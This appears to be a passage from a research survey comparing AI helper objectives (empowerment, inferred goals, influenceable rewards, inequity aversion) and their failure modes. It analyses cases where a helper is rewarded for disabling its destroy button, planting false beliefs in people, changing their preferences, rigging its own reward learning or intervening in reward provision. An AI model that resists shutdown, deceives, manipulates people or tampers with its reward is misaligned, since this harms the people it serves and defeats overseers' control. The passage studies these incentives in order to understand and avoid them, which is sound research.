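where $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The link to empowerment is loose. The information that a programmer's next token carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, and the left-hand side is a rough estimate of that uncertainty from one example.

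Training depends on the programmer's policy only through recorded text and the fixed model that judges it. The assistant learns by imitating chosen passages and receives no reward for what a programmer does afterwards. Training therefore gives it no incentive to make anyone less predictable, even though the method is based on effective empowerment.

In simulations, one language model played the programmer and a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was the assistant. With the empowering assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of 554 programming problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative way of training or limiting the same assistant. When a different model played the programmer, the rates were 28.2% and 17.0%. In that second set of runs, the programmer accepted 31.7% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 53.7% of those from an assistant limited to ten tokens per suggestion. The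 limited assistant helped solve only 15.6% of the problems, so a designer who rewarded acceptance would have picked the less useful assistant.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the empowering one and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

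The empowering assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People may have liked it because it was quieter, and the study can't separate that from the effect of stopping at the right places. Its published measures also don't include whether people solved more problems.

### From empowerment to human power

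The switchboard problem arises because capacity counts outcomes even if no one could want them. Heitzig and Potham count goals instead. Their robot has a list of goals a person might have and a model of how she would act if she had each one, but it doesn't try to find out what she actually wants.

The calculation begins with her capability for a single goal $g$, written $C_h(g)$. This is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is her expected capability one step later, multiplied by a number slightly below 1 so that later success counts for less. In effect, it is the discounted probability that she would succeed if she tried.

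Her individual power combines these capabilities over all her possible goals:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^\zeta.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose each of the four rooms is a possible goal, and ignore the discount. If every door works, her power is 2 bits. This holds even if she always goes to the kitchen, because the calculation uses whether she would reach the bathroom if she wanted to. If every door fails half the time, each capability is 1/2, the four squares sum to 1, and her power is 0 bits. Two reliable doors would give her 1 bit, so the measure favours a few dependable options over many doubtful ones.

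The next step combines people:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The positive number $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. Each person's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as their power grows, so extra power for the already powerful hardly changes the result. With $\xi = 2$, taking one person's last bit to raise three others from 1 bit never improves the result, however much those three gain. A last formula adds up power over future time steps and penalises both unevenness over time and uncertainty. The robot favours actions that score well but doesn't always choose the top one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power.

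### Short menus, false beliefs and a disabled button

Unlike capacity, this objective allows for human error. A robot that maximised capacity would offer the woman as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options, and derive an ideal number of about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer about six options.

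A person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In one worked case, a person errs 10% of the time and her capability to reach a goal shrinks by 1% with each step of delay. The robot asks once whether she meant what she said and then obeys, whereas a capacity maximiser would have no reason to ask.

The same allowance for human limits gives the robot an incentive to change people. Its model of a person depends on the state of the world, which its actions affect. Heitzig and Potham note that if a person is more rational in some situations than in others, the robot has a reason to seek those situations. It might let her rest before a decision, or teach her something. They also expect the robot to sometimes give people false beliefs about each other, if true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to clear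 a shared path only if the other helped, and each rightly expect the other not to. If the robot told each of them that the other had agreed, they would clear the path and both would gain power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between people's beliefs about others and the robot's own model of those others.

Another uncomfortable result comes from their analysis of off switches, in which the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds a bit to the person's power because it gives her one more thing to decide, but pressing destroy permanently ends the robot's help. In a numerical example where she has 100 bits of power with that help and 90 without it, the robot disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working if the chance of her using it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

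Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these behaviors are undesirable. The robot would deceive people or protect itself only where doing so increased human power as they measure it. Whether that is a failure depends largely on whether power is valuable regardless of what a person decides to do with it. The woman might understand exactly what she would lose and still want the robot gone, but her wish would count as one goal among many in the objective. The result about buttons comes from a toy model, and the prediction of false beliefs is a hypothesis that has not been formally analyzed. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They worry in particular that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and lists of goals.

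### What the helper controls in each failure

Each of these failures can be sorted by whether the helper controls the person's situation, the person herself or the record of her state.

| Failure | What the helper controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot hovers instead of landing | Situation | Du and colleagues observed it |
| Useless switches replace real goals | Situation | Proof for a constructed case |
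| Actions lead to the wrong outcomes | Situation | Proof for a constructed case |
| Person wanders at random | Person | Four-door calculation |
| Helper obstructs having a child | Situation or person | Warning from Myers and colleagues |
| Helper restricts its own observations | Record | Warning from Myers and colleagues |
| People hold false beliefs about others | Person | Hypothesis from Heitzig and Potham |
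| Destroy button stops working | Situation | Toy model |
| Convenient list of goals | Record | Warning from Heitzig and Potham |

The family could go in either category because a helper might hide the adoption forms or talk the couple out of wanting a child. Capacity would reward only hiding the forms, since it doesn't depend on what the couple wants.

The common-cause view fits every row when read broadly, but the narrow reading, which requires shaping, fits only two rows and perhaps a third. None of those comes from an experiment. The one failure that researchers have seen in a working system did not change the pilot's goals or habits. Empowerment objectives can also harm bystanders, but that is a separate matter. The proxy-specific view gains some support, because counting options that nobody wants is a fault specific to capacity, and a helper that pursued a correctly inferred goal would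 not have it.

But fixing that fault can give the robot a reason to deceive the woman, which is a problem for opponents of the narrow reading. A robot that maximises capacity ignores what she believes and how easily she gets confused, so it may overwhelm her with choices, but it gains nothing by deceiving her. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers a sensible menu because its objective depends on how her mind works, and that dependence can also reward the robot for lying to her.

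An experiment could settle whether the incentive matters in practice for effective empowerment. It would pair a helper with a simulated person whose habits can change, and record how predictable she is and how often she gets what she wants. If she became less predictable without reaching more of her goals, and a helper rewarded for capacity did not have the same effect, this would be the first direct evidence for the narrow reading from an empowerment objective.

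## Does rewarding a person's inferred goals reward changing those goals?

A robot rewarded only for outcomes the old woman wants gains nothing by giving her a board of useless switches. But it must infer what she wants from her behaviour, and its actions affect both her goals and her behaviour. It might therefore increase its reward by getting her to want something easier to provide, or to act as though she did.

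Good reasoning can protect the robot from being misled by evidence it has distorted, but not once the robot has actually changed what the person wants.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

Inverse planning assumes that people usually do what serves their goals, and works backwards from there. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, describe the usual model, which applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

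$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

Here $P(\text{goal})$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$ is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. To estimate the latter, the program works out what each action $a$ would be worth to a person with that goal, and assumes that she picks better actions more often:

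$$P(a \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the total reward she could expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best one.

Suppose the woman is in her hall between the kitchen, where she makes tea, and the sitting room, where she does the crossword. The robot considers the two goals equally likely. A step towards her goal is worth 1 more to her than a step away from it, and $\beta$ is 2. She then steps towards the kitchen with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, if she wants tea, and with probability 0.12 if she wants the crossword. When she steps towards the kitchen, the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second step raises it to 0.98.

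Now suppose the robot is blocking the sitting-room doorway. She would head for the kitchen whatever she wanted, so the two likelihoods are equal and her step is no evidence of her goal. The probability of tea should stay at 0.5, but a program that ignores the robot will still calculate 0.88.

### A helper paid in the other agent's reward

The maze in Ullman and colleagues' study contains a strong agent and a weak one. Chandra and colleagues redraw them as a robot and a cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to reach a pink tile or a green one, but only 60% of its attempts to move succeed. The robot can push the cheese along or shift a table out of its way. Each earns a fixed reward while it sits on its own goal tile and pays a small cost for moving, and the robot also gets a share of the cheese's reward:

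$$r_{\text{robot}} = r_{\text{own}} + \rho\, r_{\text{cheese}}.$$

The number $\rho$ can be 3, 1, 0, −1 or −3. A positive value makes the robot a helper, zero makes it indifferent, and a negative value makes it an opponent that gains when the cheese fails. A robot with $\rho = 3$ will accept a loss of up to 3 units if the cheese gains 1 unit.

The cheese keeps the same goal from start to finish, so this helper can't gain by changing it. The helper also can't gain by confusing anyone about the goal, because the model computes its best policy separately for each goal the cheese might have. The helper in effect knows the goal, and only someone watching has to guess it. A household robot, by contrast, has to guess the woman's goal itself, and she may change her mind.

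### A shared reward that only one player knows

Assistance games restore the uncertainty but keep the goal fixed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines them as games in which a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, which only the human knows. The idea builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced in 2016. Writing $\theta$ for the woman's goal, the robot looks for the policy that maximises

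$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are her action and the robot's. The expectation runs over the goals the robot thinks she might have. Her actual goal is settled before play begins, and nothing either player does can alter it.

The robot's guess therefore matters only as a guide to action. Suppose the right help is worth 10, the wrong help is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. With two equally likely goals, a robot that guesses can expect 5, and one that asks and gets an honest answer can expect 9. If it asks a leading question, to which the person would answer "tea" whatever she wanted, it learns nothing from the answer, and getting her to say "tea" doesn't make tea worth any more, so it can expect 4.

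*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, not on human feedback. They also give the assistant a reason to interact with the person to learn more. In a causal influence diagram of the game, no arrow runs from the assistant's decision to the person's goal, so the assistant can have no instrumental control incentive on that goal. The assistant may still gain by influencing what the person does, for instance by asking her a question.

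The guarantee comes from the assumption that her goal cannot change. That assumption is reasonable when she is choosing between tea and a crossword this afternoon, but less reasonable when a robot lives with her for years.

### Goals that can change

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption in their work on influenceable reward functions. Their dynamic-reward model adds a variable, $\theta_t$, to the usual situations, actions and rewards. It represents the person's cognitive state at step $t$, which includes anything that affects how she rates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The helper's action can change her cognitive state as well as her surroundings, and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

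If a helper keeps updating its inference and always serves the latest goal, its objective is roughly what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The person's cognitive state at each step determines that step's rating. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the helper considers.

Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist, shows what follows. In his natural state, he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy material at −100. Once influenced, he rates the material at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system does leave him alone, he returns to his natural state. The totals depend on how far ahead the system plans:

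| Steps planned | Leave Bob alone | Influence him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over $H$ steps, leaving Bob alone earns $10H$ and influencing him earns $100(H-2)$, so influencing him earns more from three steps upwards, matching the main text. The appendix repeats these payoffs for an example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana off the couch. Two of the appendix's summary tables give the wrong threshold for Bob. The first lists influencing him as optimal at every horizon, and the second lists it as optimal from two steps, although the second gives the correct threshold for Diana.

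No fixed rating of the first push would protect Bob at every planning horizon. The example's numbers are invented, and he might rate that push much lower if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he rated it at −10,000, the system would leave him alone for longer, but only until it planned 113 steps ahead. He would have to keep lowering his rating as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues consider this defense and answer that the influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in return, and the two could keep adjusting their ratings indefinitely.

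### The theorem on long horizons

Their first theorem generalises this arithmetic to cases that meet several conditions. There are finitely many states and actions, chance plays no part, and the person has exactly two possible reward functions. She starts with $\theta_0$, and can switch to $\theta_1$ only if the helper takes a particular influencing action in a state that it is able to reach. After that she can never switch back. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited run. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

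$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon,$$

where $s'$ is the state just after the switch, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never cause the switch. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person.

The proof works because the helper takes the loss from reaching the switch only once but receives the higher ratings at every later step, so a long enough run outweighs any such loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but the table shows that influencing him also increases the helper's reward. If his conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10, and the condition would hold easily.

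The theorem does not show that the influence is bad, since it would apply equally to a robot that gave the old woman a lasting love of the piano. It also does not imply that a short horizon is safe. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait benefits a website immediately, while the loss of its users' trust comes later.

### A more generous judge

Another of their examples shows the problem with adding up ratings more clearly. A person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After influence, she rates being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. Both before and after, she would rather the helper left her alone. Yet over two steps, leaving her alone gives a total of 10, while influencing her once and then stopping gives 25. Over a longer run, the policy with the highest total is to influence her at every step except the last.

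The helper gets more reward because the influenced person rates everything higher. The old woman might have become truly content or just lowered her standards, and the robot's reward would be the same either way. Someone who thinks higher ratings mean a better life could defend the robot. Carroll and colleagues think the robot should respect what both versions of her prefer, and they take the example as a reason to doubt real-time reward as an objective.

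A helper can cause such a change by altering only the person's surroundings. In a variant of the game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Her fondness for delivering onions is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, her fondness for delivering plates is $1-\theta$, and each onion she delivers moves $\theta$ halfway to 1. Suppose she starts by caring only about plates. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions gets more enjoyment from each soup. The robot can block the plates by standing in front of them. She still wants a good score, so she delivers onions instead, and after three deliveries $\theta$ has risen from 0 to 0.875.

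The extra reward is small, at most 2 points compared with 25 for a soup. But the case makes it harder to distinguish control over a person's situation from control over the person. Blocking the plates controls only her situation, yet it earns the extra reward by changing what she likes. It therefore counts as shaping and supports even the narrow reading of the common-cause view.

These examples are constructed, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the helper already knows how people's ratings change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender is closer to a test, because it had to learn that changing users brought more clicks. The examples do show that a helper can know a person's current goal accurately and still have a strong incentive to change it. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count, and find that each either permits harmful influence or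 rules out too much help.

### Steering what the helper learns

A robot can also leave the woman's goals as they are and steer its own conclusions about them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what their reward function is while already trying to maximise it. Let $h$ be the complete history of what the agent did and saw. A learning process assigns each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$, and the agent picks a policy $\pi$ to maximise

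$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice in the inner sum, where it determines both how well the agent scores on each reward function and which reward function it ends up with. An agent can therefore score higher by arranging to learn that an easy goal was the right one.

Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue, and takes the answer as final. Banking is easy and pays 10, while medicine is hard and pays 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

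| What the parents would say | Kind of learning process | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since both give the same answer |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | It may change the answer, but in no predictable direction |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | It decides the career |

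An uninfluenceable process learns about a fact that the agent cannot affect. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it expects to learn, on average. This is a weaker condition, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is supposed to win with whichever colour a coin toss assigns it. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns reward when its own side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour it is rewarded for making win, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

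A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss that no possible goal would justify. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either career. The child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, since $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point available from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process carries this danger, because one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does worse, with certainty, than some alternative on every reward function the agent might learn.

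They also trained simple learning agents on a small grid, with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south and a parent on either side. Each step cost 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent weighted the two careers equally. When both parents would have said "doctor", this agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It calculated its reward as 4.9, half the value of the money minus the cost of a step, but its reward under the doctor's reward function was −0.1. An agent that used the answer the mother would have given went south for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

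A household robot might behave the same way if it expected the woman to ask for a bath, which takes an hour of careful lifting. By never asking her what she wanted, it could remain half convinced that she wanted tea, and make tea.

The parents on the grid never change their minds, and the agent can't persuade them. The agent fails by controlling what reaches its own memory. On the broad reading, the common-cause view can count this as control over the measured state, because that state includes the agent's estimate of a goal. The narrow reading doesn't cover this failure, because the agent doesn't change anyone.

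### Acting for an observer

To steer an inference deliberately, an agent needs to search for actions that will make an observer reach a chosen conclusion. Chandra and colleagues built a program that does this for animated stories. It treats the audience as an inverse planner and looks for the sequence of moves that produces the beliefs a storyteller has asked for. To make the robot look helpful, for example, it maximises

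$$\sum_t P(\rho > 0 \mid \text{the animation up to step } t),$$

where $\rho$ is again the robot's concern for the cheese. For a plot twist, it makes the robot look helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. The robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, apparently as a kindness, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

The method works on people. In one study, viewers of these animations were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between the characters than viewers who saw characters simply pursuing their goals. But the program had more control than any helper would. It chose both characters' moves and even whether the cheese's attempts to move, which could fail, succeeded. Its simulated audience also took each move as an attempt to reach a goal, without considering that a director might have staged it.

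A household robot could partly direct the woman's movements by choosing where to stand. Suppose that, in the hall example, making tea is worth 10 if she wants tea, helping with the crossword is worth 4 if she wants that, and the wrong help is worth nothing. A separate program observes her first step, infers her goal by inverse planning and rewards the robot accordingly. The robot can let her walk freely or stand in the sitting-room doorway.

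| How the program infers her goal | She walks freely | Robot blocks the sitting room |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the robot's position | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Allowing for the robot's position | 6.2 | 5.0 |

If she walks freely, the robot learns something from her step and can usually provide the right help. If the robot blocks the doorway, she always goes towards the kitchen. The naive program then rewards the robot as if there were an 88% chance that she wanted the tea it made, although the true chance is 50%. The robot has a reason to block her way only if the program that calculates its reward doesn't account for the blocking.

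### When correct reasoning is enough

The second row of that table is the main defence of inferred goals. A helper that reasons correctly about its own effect on the evidence will discount whatever it has staged. The general result follows from Bayes' rule. Let $o$ be an observation and $a$ the robot's action. If the action does not affect her goal $\theta$, then

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid o, a) = P(\theta).$$

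Whichever action the robot takes, its later belief, averaged over everything it might see, equals its earlier one. It can choose how informative its action is, but it can't choose an action that it expects to make tea look more likely. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable.

The defence needs the goal to be a fact that the robot cannot alter. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is, whereas one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward. But the designers could specify the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never switched the agent on. The agent might still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about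 what would otherwise have been there.

Similarly, a family could tell the robot to serve the goals that the woman would have had without it. To do this, the robot would need a good model of the life she would have led. The family might also want to correct the robot later, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

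The robot must also understand how its behaviour affects hers. Parking in a doorway is an obvious intervention, but she might also go to the kitchen because the robot's motor annoys her, and the robot might infer that she is thirsty. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring robot sometimes accidentally cut off its own evidence by putting a block on the true goal. Such mistakes can happen without any incentive, but if the program that calculates the reward uses a fixed, faulty model, the robot can learn to exploit the fault, as it would in the hall.

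Even a correct account of cause and effect may not be enough. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent can never separate a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. Suppose the woman presses a green button whenever the robot has pleased her. The robot might conclude that she wants good tea, or that she wants the button pressed. Each press fits both explanations equally, so a robot that starts at even odds stays at even odds. If the second explanation is right, the robot should press the button itself.

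The argument makes a few assumptions about an advanced agent planning in an unfamiliar environment, and it concerns what such an agent would conclude, not what existing robots do. Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about several proposed remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In an assistance game, the difficulty is the robot's starting list of possible goals. If the list includes "she wants the button pressed", Bayes' rule won't remove it. The designer could leave it out, but would also have to leave out every variation that fits the same evidence.

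All of this concerns mistaken conclusions about a goal that does not change. Suppose instead that the robot keeps hiding the woman's pen until she gives up crosswords and starts drinking tea in the afternoon. When she walks to the kitchen, the robot correctly infers that she wants tea, so there is no distortion for it to discount. The averaging rule no longer applies either, because the robot's action has changed the probability of the goal itself. A more accurate model of her would only help the robot predict which of her habits it could change for the most reward.

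The designer could instead count only the goals she had before the robot arrived. The robot would then get no reward for meeting new goals, but it could still gain by changing her, because the best way to serve an old goal may change her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would come to dislike the life once he took it up. An assistant that serves his original ambition does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though this turns him against it.

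## Do inequity aversion and influence rewards fail in the same way?

Inequity aversion and influence rewards fail differently. An inequity-averse helper can raise its reward by lowering the other agent's payoff, which is a form of control, or by wasting its own payoff, which controls nobody. An influence reward directly rewards control, so we would expect to find control behind its failures. The comparison is still useful because researchers tried both rewards in the same two games, where the influence reward often did well.

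### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, a small group of learning agents, usually five, shares a grid with apples. Each agent sees only the area around itself. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects. Episodes last 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while waste covers less than 40% of a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it reaches that level. Every episode starts at that level, so an agent has to clean the river before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no points, and while one agent cleans, the others can collect the apples that result.

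In Harvest, apples regrow without any work, but only near other apples. An apple has a 5% chance of growing back per step with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a point, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode.

Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit costs the agent that fires it 1 point and costs the target 50.

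A group can score high in these games without its agents holding back for each other's sake. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes an earlier version of Harvest in which the beam temporarily removed its target from play. The agents first stripped the orchard, but later learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left so few harvesters that the apples could recover. Similarly, Jaques and colleagues found that their Harvest totals rose whenever one agent failed to learn to collect apples, so they excluded those runs.

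In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), frontier models played open-ended versions of these games, and none fully resolved either dilemma. In the Cleanup version, the agents actively cleaned the river at first, but over successive trials more of them left the cleaning to others. One agent wrote in its notes that it could rely on the rest to clean while it harvested.

### Envy and guilt as a formula

Inequity aversion comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) used it to explain why the same kinds of people look selfish in some experiments and fair in others. In one type of experiment, each person can pay into a common fund that benefits the whole group. Across the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 people paid in nothing in the final round. In one experiment where people could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything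 they had.

Their explanation is that some people dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0),$$

where $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other's. The envy weight $\alpha$ sets how much it hurts to be behind, and the guilt weight $\beta$ sets how much it hurts to be ahead. In a larger group, the player makes the same comparison with each of the others and averages the penalties. Gaps between two other players don't count, so a robot looking after a married couple would be indifferent to how the husband fared compared with the wife.

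Fehr and Schmidt assume envy ($\alpha$) is at least as strong as guilt ($\beta$), and that $\beta$ is below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $\beta = 1$, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to narrow the gap, which they call "very implausible". They see no reason for an upper limit on envy. With $\alpha = 4$, a player who is behind will give up a dollar if that costs the other player more than $1.25, and they assume about one person in ten has an $\alpha$ this high.

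### What the learning agents did

Hughes and colleagues turned the formula into a reward for learning agents. They had to deal with timing, because two agents who do equally well over an episode will rarely eat an apple at the same step. Their agents therefore compare running totals that fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the score of agent $j$ at step $t$, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a number below 1 that sets how fast old apples fade. If it is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago counts for about a third of a fresh one. Each agent can see everyone's running total, and its reward at each step is

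$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. The best weights they found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

A guilt weight of 0.05 can outweigh the reward for an apple because the penalty repeats. An agent that is ahead of everyone is penalized for an apple again at every later step until the apple fades from its total. The penalties for one apple add up to roughly $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, ignoring the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.967, they total about 1.5 points, which is more than the apple is worth. The limit that keeps Fehr and Schmidt's players from throwing money away therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the learning version.

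Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning, and the group collected plenty of apples. Cleaning is the fastest way to reduce guilt there because it makes apples for others to eat. But the method needed a group of guilty agents, and Hughes and colleagues describe such agents as "quite exploitable". In Harvest, guilt helped only a little.

Envy, by contrast, did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the orchard, because it fined the agents that took too much. These fines took away much of what the group gained. Jaques and colleagues later published a comparison in which the best inequity-averse groups scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, while ordinary learners scored 89 and 485.

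Part of this success had little to do with fairness. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, the benefit disappeared. In Harvest, envy led to effective policing only if the penalty arrived while others were overeating. A selfish learner struggles to connect an apple eaten now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later. The envy and guilt penalties provide an earlier signal, which could help even an agent with no interest in anyone else.

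### Taking from the other agent

Suppose a helper has a payoff of 4, the other agent has 10, and the helper's envy weight is 5. The helper's utility is $4 - 5 \times 6 = -26$. If the other agent loses one unit and nobody gains it, the helper's utility rises to −21. Each further unit lost adds another 5 until both have 4. Giving the other agent an extra unit would lower the helper's utility by 5.

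In the old woman's house, this could be a day when the robot has finished four chores and her comfort score is 10. The robot gains by turning down her heating. It would gain slightly more by finishing another chore, which is worth 6, so the incentive to make her colder matters most when the robot has no useful work left or finds the work harder than turning down the thermostat.

This failure fits the broad reading of the common-cause view. The robot would gain nothing from turning the heating down if her comfort stayed at 10, so it has an instrumental control incentive on her comfort. It acts on her situation and does not need to change her goals or beliefs.

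Hughes and colleagues saw learning agents do much the same. In a game called Take apples, two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The player in the poorer room can press a button that removes every apple the richer player hasn't yet collected, but gains no apples by pressing it. Ordinary learners didn't press the button, while envious ones did.

The same incentive led to the good result in Harvest, where an envious agent fined others because they were ahead. The fined agents could learn to eat less, and the apples they left behind kept the orchard alive, so this shaping made the group better off. In Take apples, nobody had anything to learn from losing the apples. A defender of the common-cause view can count the button as a case of control leading to harm, but has to accept that control also explains the best result of envy.

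### Destroying one's own surplus

With the payoffs reversed, the helper has 10 and the other agent has 4. If the guilt weight is 1.5, the helper's utility is $10 - 1.5 \times 6 = 1$. If it destroys six units of its own, both have 4, the penalty disappears and its utility rises to 4. The robot could do this by dirtying the dishes it has just washed until its tally of chores fell to the woman's comfort score, which would leave her as cold as before.

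The helper would rather share its surplus than destroy it. Handing over three units would leave both agents with 7 and give the helper a utility of 7. If it could raise the other agent to 10 without giving up any units, its utility would be 10. It destroys its surplus only when helping is impossible or would require giving up too many units.

Control over the other agent does not cause this failure. The other agent's payoff is 4 whether or not the helper destroys anything, so replacing that payoff with the value it would have had under a different decision changes nothing. The helper therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the payoff in this example, under the formal definition. Neither reading of the common-cause view can explain the waste.

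A guilt weight of 1.5 breaks Fehr and Schmidt's own rule, and with any weight below 1 the helper would lose more by destroying a unit than it saved in guilt. Lowering the weight would therefore fix the problem, but it would leave the helper's power over the other agent unchanged. The example is also only a calculation, and Hughes and colleagues report no agent that wasted apples to reduce its guilt penalty. In another of their small games, agents with this penalty benefited the other player by giving apples away at a loss to themselves.

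Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. The objection is that equality can't be all that matters, because then making some people worse off and nobody better off could count as an improvement. Egalitarians often answer that levelling down is an improvement in only one respect, and that the loss of welfare can outweigh the gain in equality.

A designer can keep a preference for equality without rewarding losses that benefit no one. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses proportional fairness, a rule from telecommunications that adds up the logarithms of everyone's payoffs. With equal weights, this ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the payoffs together.

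| Helper's payoff | Other agent's payoff | Utility with envy 5 and guilt 1.5 | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −26 | 40 |
| 4 | 9 | −21 | 36 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Taking a unit from the other agent or destroying one's own surplus lowers the product, while sharing equally raises it. Both objectives depend on the same two payoffs, and the helper has the same power over them. Changing only the function removes both failures, as the proxy-specific view predicts.

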